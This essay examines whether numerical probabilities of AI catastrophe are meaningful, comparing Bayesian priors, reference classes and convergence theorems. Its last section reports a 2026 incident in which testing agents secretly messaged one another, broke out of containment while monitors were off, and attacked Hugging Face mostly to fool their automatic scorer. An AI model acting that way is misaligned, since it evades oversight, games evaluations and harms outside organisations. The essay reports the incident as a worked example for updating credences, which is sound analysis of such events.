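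A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this, including the point that a forecasting record measures a person, because credences belong to people. If the things Alexander calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, other people can use his 80% without deciding whether it matches an objective probability. The pub quiz is less helpful, since someone who knows how good she is at geography may not know how good she is at forecasting wars.

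In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Alexander answers the charge that numbers replace arguments. He compares quoting the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither statement is an argument, but each lets the listener know that somebody informed has arguments worth reading. The comparison is fair about what quoting Bengio does, but it makes the quote sound weightier than it is, because climatologists largely agree with one another and AI researchers don't.

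Masrani proposes instead that we think of possible actions, criticise each as hard as possible, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. Alexander imagined a president who learns that an alien craft is approaching and puts the military on alert, but not the banana plantations. He thought this showed that the president considered an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani says the president has merely noticed that alerting the plantations would achieve nothing.

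Criticism alone seems unable to settle the release example. "The system may have a hidden flaw" is a true criticism of releasing it whether the chance of a flaw is 3% or 20%, yet releasing it is better at 3% and repairing it is better at 20%. Masrani could allow numbers here, because the audit supplies data. But a company with no audit would still have to judge whether a flaw was likely enough to justify a delay, and that judgement is a rough credence even if nobody writes it down. Masrani is more persuasive about where options come from. An expected utility calculation ranks only the options someone has already listed, whereas Masrani, when a friend asked whether to quit his job, suggested part-time work or a leave of absence.

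### What a number adds to words

Alexander first argues that numbers can distinguish between likelihoods that ordinary phrases group together. An expert who thinks people won't land on Mars by 2050 might call a landing "very unlikely", but she would say the same of reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy. She could invent more phrases and teach everyone what they mean, but it is simpler to say 5%. A space agency might well plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, even though "unlikely" describes both.

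Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that numbers improve communication about extinction. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. But the example seems to support using numbers more than it counts against it, because listeners who heard only that Khan was an optimist would not have known how much risk she saw.

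People who give numerical probabilities, rather than saying only "very unlikely", also commit themselves in advance to limits on how far later evidence can move them. Suppose a sceptic gives a one in a million chance to extinction from AI and a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI systems shut down a national power grid. A more worried person gives 10% to extinction and 80% to the attack. If the attack happens, each person's new probability of extinction should be P(extinction | attack), which can't exceed P(extinction)/P(attack). The sceptic can therefore rise to at most one in ten thousand, and the worried person to at most 12.5%. If the sceptic instead moved to one in a thousand, she would have to admit that something was wrong with her earlier numbers or abandon the Bayesian rule for updating them.

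A probability describes the balance between possible outcomes. It doesn't show how much its holder knows, and Alexander thinks it doesn't have to. He gives heads a 50% probability for a fair coin, for a coin he suspects is biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the figure can ask.

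But the missing information can matter a lot. Suppose a coin is biased to land either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, and both biases are equally likely. The credence in heads is 50%. If the first toss lands heads, the credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. For a coin known to be fair, it stays at 50%. Someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know whether her 50% is like the first coin's or the fair coin's. Alexander is right that she can ask, but a newspaper reader who sees "10%" in a headline usually can't.

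### Whether the number is reliable

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, but they object that nobody has a good way of arriving at this one. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust a subjective judgement.

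Insurers estimate a driver's risk by induction from past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for their purposes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock defends the method even for political events that look unique, such as a Greek exit from the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree but think that extinction by AI is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's cases. They argue that the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong, since Alexander observes that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which is a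 reason to start with a low probability, although it doesn't determine the exact number.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Real forecasts rarely have such a clear basis, but forecasts of asteroid impacts come close. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when human-level systems will arrive by assuming that they need about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind this prediction far more tenuous than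 those about asteroids. These assumptions also have no bearing on whether people would lose control of such systems.

A reader commenting on the essay points out another difference. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and then work out how much a deflection programme would help. For AI, it is hard to say what "nobody does anything" would mean, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A forecaster who wants to give the risk "without safeguards" has to specify which safeguards she is leaving out.

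The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Participants gave these estimates after spending months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the published explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

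Alexander's best evidence for subjective forecasts comes from a team called Samotsvety. If the team puts the chance that a president will be impeached at 17%, he says, that number has properties that 38% lacks. Events the team puts at 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would reach a similar number, and it moves in the right direction when news arrives. An oil trader who relied on it would also do better over many such decisions than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of the event.

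This is a good argument about impeachment, but Alexander's own 20% for extinction by AI before 2100 doesn't clearly have any of these properties. Nobody can check its calibration, informed people haven't converged on it, and they disagree about which events should change it. He concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about politics, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a weakly held opinion. That is reasonable if the aim is to report an opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone else should rely on the number.

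### Whether skill carries over to questions nobody can score

A good record on forecasting questions with known answers may not be a reason to trust someone's forecast on a question without one. Narayanan and Kapoor ask us to imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not start to expect aliens, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

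Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument about rare events. In their example, forecaster F knows the true chance of every event, and forecaster G knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's forecasts differ from F's on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. The expected difference between their average Brier scores (the squared-error measure) is on the order of 0.01³, or about one in a million, which is far smaller than the chance variation in the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

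The trillion figure assumes that F and G answer different questions and are compared on their overall averages. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where G has raised a forecast to 1%, so most of the chance variation cancels out and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. An examiner could also look at the low forecasts separately. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that is suspicious, because the chance of it would be only about 5% if the forecasts were right. A habit of calling one-in-a-million events 1% likely can therefore be detected on everyday questions. The examiner would still have to assume that the forecaster treats extinction in the same way as everyday long shots, which the alien example calls into doubt.

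Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some contests also use the logarithmic score, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the top of her range, but they correct this in a footnote, saying that she does best to report the average. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%. A Bayesian would call that average her credence and would not consider it inflated.

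Questions closer to the subject might make a better test than elections. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast a graded series of disasters caused by AI. The smallest are the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and the largest is the death of 10% of the world's population. The systems give that largest disaster a probability of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which people can observe. We probably would if large disasters were bigger versions of small ones, but we would learn less if a takeover depended on abilities that no system causing a small disaster had.

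Making a question easy to score can also make its answer less informative. More than 1,300 forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively gave a 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The detailed criteria defined success by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought that passing those exams would be little evidence that AI could replace workers, let alone endanger humanity.

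### What people use the numbers for

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries that people without technical training hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team and assume it is an ordinary expert estimate. Shendruk similarly says that the number gets its credibility from the speaker's reputation when it should get it from data. Scribner reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, who gives an estimate himself, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

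Harford asks what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, and others attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, based his methods on Newton's physics. They didn't work especially well, but he did well by heavily advertising his successes. Harford suspects that forecasts about AI distract people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what sort of machine would supply it. Even with an exactly right forecast, the company would not have known to expect laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who knew the correct p(doom) still wouldn't know whether to worry more about engineered viruses or about AI systems that resist control.

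The philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), goes further, telling The Irish Times that forecasts are guesses shaped by people's wishes and that for some people they may partly be marketing. She also thinks the attention forecasts receive raises the risk, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to whoever promises safety.

These are objections to a practice, and they would apply even if 10% were exactly right, since a company can profit from a true warning. Véliz's claim that fear raises the risk is also a prediction, and the opposite seems possible, since frightened people sometimes take precautions. She also writes in her book that the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than another group's 30.5% forecast, which requires some opinion about how likely a catastrophe is.

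### Whether a government may act on it

Someone who quotes odds for a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can take the bet or leave it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government is different, because banning companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download would deprive people of their benefits, and a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who relies on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster must first explain it to the official.

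Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they allow that companies and other private decision-makers may find the results helpful. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added that it is generally good to be quantitative about forecasts and that Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make them. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they also accept expected utility calculations about pandemics, citing a 2019 report that estimated adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. They reject the same calculations for extinction by AI because they think the probabilities have no comparable support.

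The exception for private decisions is hard to defend when the decision is whether to release a dangerous system. Véliz points out that the people who bear most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions. If a government needs a publicly defensible estimate before it restricts a company, it seems fair to ask for one from the company before the company exposes everyone else to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the danger. Someone who thinks people also have a right not to be put in danger would divide the burden differently.

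Their own advice also relies on judgements about probability. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and another reader, commenting on the 2024 essay, asks how they can know this if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader accepts this but asks for policies that would also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A cheap measure could easily do some good if the risk is negligible and still be far too weak if Hubinger is right.

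## Choosing a starting probability without close precedents

Bayes' theorem updates an existing probability, so anyone applying it to AI needs a starting probability, or prior. The company in the release example might have a record of similar systems, but nobody has a record of how civilisations fared after building human-level AI. Philosophers, mathematicians and forecasters have proposed ways to choose a prior without such a record, but every method leaves some choice to its user, and different choices can produce very different probabilities.

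### Equal credence in each possibility

According to the principle of indifference, a person should have equal credences in two claims if her evidence supports neither more than the other. For an unfamiliar six-sided die, she would give each face a probability of 1/6. With AI, the probability of doom depends on how she divides up the possible futures. If she distinguishes only doom and its absence, doom gets 1/2. If she distinguishes extinction, disempowerment and neither, each gets 1/3, so doom, which covers the first two, gets 2/3. If she then splits "neither" into a stagnant future, a prosperous one and one in which governments ban advanced AI, doom falls to 2/5.

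The same problem arises with quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 cm. Treating all possible lengths as equally likely gives a 1/3 chance that the side is under 2 cm, but treating all possible areas as equally likely gives 1/5. Suppose a forecaster knows only that human-level AI is between 10 and 40 years away. If she treats all arrival times as equally likely, the chance that it comes within 20 years is 1/3. If she instead treats all average speeds of progress as equally likely, from 1/40 to 1/10 of the work that remains today per year, the chance is 2/3.

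Roger White replied in 2010 that the forecaster can't be equally ignorant about the times and about the speeds. In his view, those two judgements already contradict each other before she assigns any credences, so the principle doesn't cause the contradiction. He may be right, but she still has to find out which judgement to give up. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for priors that stay the same under a change of scale. For the forecaster, this means spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the time, which gives a chance of 1/2 whether she thinks in times or in speeds. Their method doesn't help with a list such as "extinction, disempowerment, neither", because the list has no scale to change.

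Few people would defend a 50% credence in doom on these grounds, but a weaker version of the reasoning is common. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Knowing little about an event is no reason to think it likely, since people know little about many things that almost certainly won't happen.

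The way a question is asked can matter even more. In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 when answering in percentages. The institute later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be a very poor guide to the risk, and neither seems to be an opinion people held before they were asked.

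### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. His method also works for an event that has never happened. A forecaster can treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing human-level AI, and spread her credence evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1.

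If p were known, the probability of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the probability of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability of m more failures after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore

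1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

The estimate depends on when we start counting, which the rule doesn't specify. If we count from 1956, when AI research became a field at a Dartmouth College workshop, there have been 70 years of failure, and the chance of human-level AI within the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. If we count instead from 2012, when a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to adopt the methods they use today, there have been only 14 years of failure, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%.

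The rule also implies an oddly high chance of early success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) points out that it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. The unit matters much less after a long run of failures. Counting 840 failed months since 1956 gives 12.5% for the next ten years, almost the same as counting years. However, the current figure is still inflated, because the starting chance was far too high and 70 years of failure have only partly offset it.

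The rule can even break the laws of probability if people apply it carelessly. Suppose they use it to estimate the chance that each of nine companies will build the first human-level AI within ten years. No company has built one in 70 years, so the rule gives each a chance of about 12%. The nine chances add up to 111%, though at most one company can be first. The rule would also give about a 12% chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years, since that hasn't happened in 70 years either.

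### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its starting assumptions. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI, and he asked what she should believe in 2021. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

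His user chooses a start date, a unit for the trials and a probability of success on the first trial. She also chooses how quickly failures should lower that probability. With Davidson's preferred setting for this last choice and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within m trials after n failures is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N = 2. After 64 years without success, it gives a 20% chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036, while N = 300 gives 4%.

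In Davidson's formula, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, and people can have an opinion about how long a project will take without identifying its first trial. This weakens an objection from a reader commenting on the explainer *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, who says there was no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. People still need some basis for their opinion, and Davidson looked for one in four reference classes.

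| Reference class | Suggested first-year probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

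Mathematical conjectures have the best data of Davidson's reference classes, but he thinks they resemble AGI the least. For the most relevant class, he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. He allowed for this in his cautious figure and settled on a starting probability between 1/1000 and 1/100.

He then varied what counted as a trial. It could be a calendar year, a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. AI research was growing faster than research in general, and computing power was growing faster still, so the research and computing definitions gave more trials before 2036.

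| Trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The start date matters less than under Laplace's rule, unless it is very early. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and each calendar year counted as a trial, starting in 1956 gives 8.9%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%. Davidson thought the second figure was misleading because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the figure rose to 5%. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and he acknowledged that he set the weights behind it by intuition.

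Some forecasts from 2026 are far higher. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. It also predicted that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such AI arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected a longer wait, with a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists.

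Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close researchers were to AGI, so these figures don't show that his prior was wrong. He expected the omission to make his near-term figures too high, since the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. By 2026 it seems more likely to make them too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Someone who moves from 8% to 50% must think the evidence is about 11.5 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. People can debate whether the evidence is that strong without also debating the prior.

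They also need to be sure they are forecasting the same thing. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 as the date. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is surprisingly large.

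### Reference classes for a catastrophe

Davidson's classes concern when AGI will arrive. To estimate how likely it would then be to kill everyone, people have tried comparisons with extinct species, earlier technologies and earlier economic revolutions.

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. But most of those species never met a competitor much more intelligent than themselves. Australia and the Americas lost most of their largest mammals after humans arrived, although researchers dispute how much of this the climate caused. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a new and more capable competitor will use these large mammals as the reference class instead, and her starting probability will be thousands of times higher. Critics can answer that humans design AI systems and can decide whether to deploy them, while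 those mammals had no such control over humans.

Laplace's rule can estimate the chance that a new technology will wipe out humanity, but the answer depends on which past technologies we count. If we count a thousand major inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 1,002. However, most inventions, such as the bicycle, never had the power to kill everyone, so they are poor evidence about a technology that might. If we count only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, there have been two trials and no extinctions, and the rule gives 1 in 4. The historical record also can't include an invention that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to write it down.

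The adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution are the usual examples of changes as large as the one people expect from AI. Humanity survived both, and industrialisation eventually made most people much richer, but engines also replaced almost all working horses. Whether this precedent is encouraging depends on whether humans would be in the position of the factory owners or the horses, which we can't determine from the history of the Industrial Revolution. Two cases are also too few to support a precise estimate.

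More data wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the numbers follow a regular pattern in which larger attacks are steadily rarer. When titotal extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone, he got a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and he extended it by a further factor of ten million. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

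Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such comparisons for AI. Davidson uses several weak ones, gets a rough limit from each, and weights them by relevance. This seems better than relying on one class, but for a catastrophe the result depends mostly on how much weight the most alarming class gets. Suppose a person gives 90% of the weight to the 1 in 10,000 estimate from mammals and 10% to the 1 in 4 estimate from dangerous technologies. Her average is about 2.5%, nearly all of it from dangerous technologies.

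### Preferring simple hypotheses

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that uses no reference class. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible observations, and gave a program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write starts out 1,024 times less probable. The prior therefore quantifies the familiar advice to prefer simple theories. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every hypothesis, though, so people can only approximate the method.

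The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language it takes 20 bits to write down a family of models that makes an AI catastrophe 90% likely, and 30 bits to write down a family that makes it 1% likely. If these are the only hypotheses, the credence in a catastrophe is about 90%. In a language that reverses the two lengths, the credence is about 1.1%.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can change the odds between two hypotheses. A program of fixed length can translate programs from one language into another. If this translator is at most c bits long in either direction, the odds can differ by at most a factor of 2²ᶜ. This limit doesn't grow as evidence accumulates, so enough evidence in favour of one hypothesis will outweigh the choice of language. Until then, the limit is little help. In the example, a 10-bit translator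 in each direction would be enough to reverse the odds, and translating between real theories of AI would probably take far more bits.

### Rival frameworks and the same evidence

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (February 2026) argues that evidence can't settle the probability of an AI catastrophe. It calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen one, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it.

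The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable about an asteroid. We can think of each framework as a programming language in which its own conclusions are short. If both frameworks fit everything that has happened so far, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1 and each side keeps its prior. New events may even widen the disagreement. When an AI system finds many security flaws, one side may conclude that AI abilities are advancing faster than humans can control them, and the other that governments will now recognize the danger and regulate.

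A reader replied by imagining intelligent aliens who have never seen a meteor strike but could use physics to work out what would happen if a moon-sized one were heading for their planet. The reader thought everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics was likewise more than enough for an ideal reasoner to settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations that build superintelligence. The essayist answered that the aliens already know how meteors work, whereas people disagree about the mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe. Unlimited computing power wouldn't supply observations that favour one mechanism over another.

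The essayist seems right that a large amount of data can leave a question open, but assumes without proof that the rival frameworks fit present data equally well. Frameworks that predict different behaviour from AI systems can gain or lose support well before a catastrophe. The essayist also claims that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't override the priors, but that can't be true of every pessimistic view. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% a year would have to give a thousand safe years a probability of about 1 in 23,000. The claim holds only for views on which the danger begins at a threshold nobody has crossed yet.

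The essay also argues that if "catastrophe" means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite record can prove that one has happened, because humanity might still recover later. Any test that gives an answer after a finite time must therefore misjudge some possible futures. This is a good reason to avoid the word "permanent" in a forecast, but forecasters can still ask whether everyone will be dead by 2036.

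As a remedy, the essayist proposes that the rival camps agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One such event might be an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources.

### When shared evidence brings people together

Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Their general answer to worries about differing priors is that they expect shared evidence to bring people's estimates together eventually. In the release example, one flag from the audit raised the company's estimate from 3% to 20% and its colleague's from 30% to 77%. If two more audits, each independent of the others, also raised flags, the estimates would reach 94% and 99.5%.

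David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's priors and E₁, E₂, ... the evidence they both receive. Under certain conditions, each person should be certain that

the largest value of |P(A | E₁, ..., Eₙ) − Q(A | E₁, ..., Eₙ)| over all claims A about the sequence of observations

shrinks to zero as n grows. Both people must conditionalize on the same endless sequence of evidence, and they must agree about which claims have probability zero. Their credences must also obey the addition rule for infinitely many exclusive claims, a requirement that some Bayesians dispute. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem about hypotheses, which requires evidence that can tell the hypotheses apart.

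With AI, any of the substantive conditions may fail. If one person gives zero probability to AI systems ever pursuing goals of their own and another doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have shown that the opinions of such people can rationally diverge permanently. The evidence isn't fully shared either, since employees of AI companies see test results that outsiders don't.

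Even where the conditions hold, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the long run may be too long. If each new observation had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, it would take about 65 of them to match the three audit flags. Two people could disagree about extinction until the day it happened without contradicting the theorem, so it doesn't help anyone who has to decide before then.

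### Whether two informed people can differ a hundredfold

Suppose two people know the same facts about AI and agree on how strongly each piece of evidence counts, but one gives extinction this century a 0.1% chance and the other gives it 10%. Their odds are 1:999 and 1:9, which differ by a factor of 111. This difference comes entirely from their priors.

A subjective Bayesian can accept that two people with different starting probabilities are both rational. Colin Howson has compared probability theory to deductive logic, which people can use to check whether their premises are consistent but not to choose them. The drawback of this view is that a person could observe a hundred black ravens and become less confident that the next one will be black without breaking any probability rule. Likewise, someone could become less worried about AI after each accident it caused and still be coherent.

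Objective Bayesians think that rational people must also avoid bias, for example by treating possibilities equally unless they have grounds not to. On a strict version of this view, the same evidence supports only one prior, so if two people with the same evidence choose different priors, at least one of them has made a mistake. But objective Bayesians disagree about how to find that prior. Rudolf Carnap looked for symmetries in the language a person uses, while Jaynes looked for them in the physical problem, and neither approach shows how to divide up the possible futures of AI.

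Davidson's work suggests a position between these views. He rejected Laplace's prior, although it is coherent, because it would have made AGI 91% likely by 1966, which hardly anyone would defend. People can therefore criticise even a coherent prior for its other implications. But the inputs he didn't reject still gave probabilities from 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036. The reference classes for extinction differ more, giving 1 in 10,000 for mammals and 1 in 4 for dangerous technologies. So it seems that two careful people could differ a hundredfold without either being able to show that the other had made a mistake. An objective Bayesian may insist that one of them has, but to show it she would have to say which reference class is right and why.

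## Updating on evidence about AI

Two people whose starting probabilities differ a hundredfold can still agree on how much a piece of news should shift their odds. In the release example, the company could calculate this likelihood ratio from the audit's error rates. News about AI comes without error rates, so people have to estimate the ratio by judgement, which they can do much better for some claims than for others.

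### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. It intended its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to work separately and without internet access. Investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mostly looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could fool it.

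OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's usual monitors were not running on these tests. One of its teams had noticed messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people handling a security incident in early July didn't know how significant what that team had seen was.

Suppose an observer was 70% confident before July that leading AI developers could reliably contain the agents they test. To update on the break-in, she has to define "reliably". If she takes it to mean at most a 1% chance per year that such agents break into another organisation, she has one of the two probabilities she needs, because the break-in had a probability of at most 1% if the claim is true.

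Unreliable containment could mean anything from slightly leaky containment to none at all, so she has to average over the possibilities. If containment is unreliable, she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the yearly risk is 10% and a one-third chance that it is 40%, which averages to 20%. The break-in is therefore 20 times as probable if containment is unreliable as if it is reliable. This raises the odds of unreliable containment from 3:7 to 60:7, so her credence in reliable containment falls from 70% to about 10%.

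Her inputs are guesses, so she should try other values. A likelihood ratio of 5 would leave her 32% confident in the claim, and a ratio of 50 about 4%, so she should doubt it in either case. She doesn't need to estimate the probability of every detail, such as the exact number of agents and the messages they sent. That exact combination is very unlikely under either hypothesis, and only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

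The monitors were off during the break-in, so a defender of the developers might call it an unfair test. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. These findings support a different claim, that developers can contain agents when they use all their safeguards. If the break-in had a 10% probability if that claim is true and 20% if it is false, a 70% credence in the claim falls only to 54%. But a company that leaves its safeguards off may do so again, so a forecast of whether a break-in will happen next year should use the original claim.

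### From containment to catastrophe

The same observer has a 10% credence that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. Suppose the break-in is evidence about this only through what it reveals about containment in 2026. She thinks containment is unreliable today in 40% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 29% of those that don't, which fits her overall figure of 30%. The probability of the break-in is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1%, or 8.6%, given an eventual catastrophe, and 6.5% given no catastrophe.

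| Claim | Break-in probability if true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Credence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment is unreliable | 20% | 1% | 20 | 30% | 90% |
| AI eventually causes a catastrophe | 8.6% | 6.5% | 1.3 | 10% | 13% |

The ratio shrinks from 20 to 1.3 because she thinks unreliable containment in 2026 is common both in futures with a catastrophe and in futures without one. Catastrophe may be avoided because developers improve containment in time, or because the agents that escape are never able to do much harm. More break-ins of the same kind would hardly change her credence in catastrophe, which would rise only from 12.8% to 13.3% even if she became certain that containment was unreliable.

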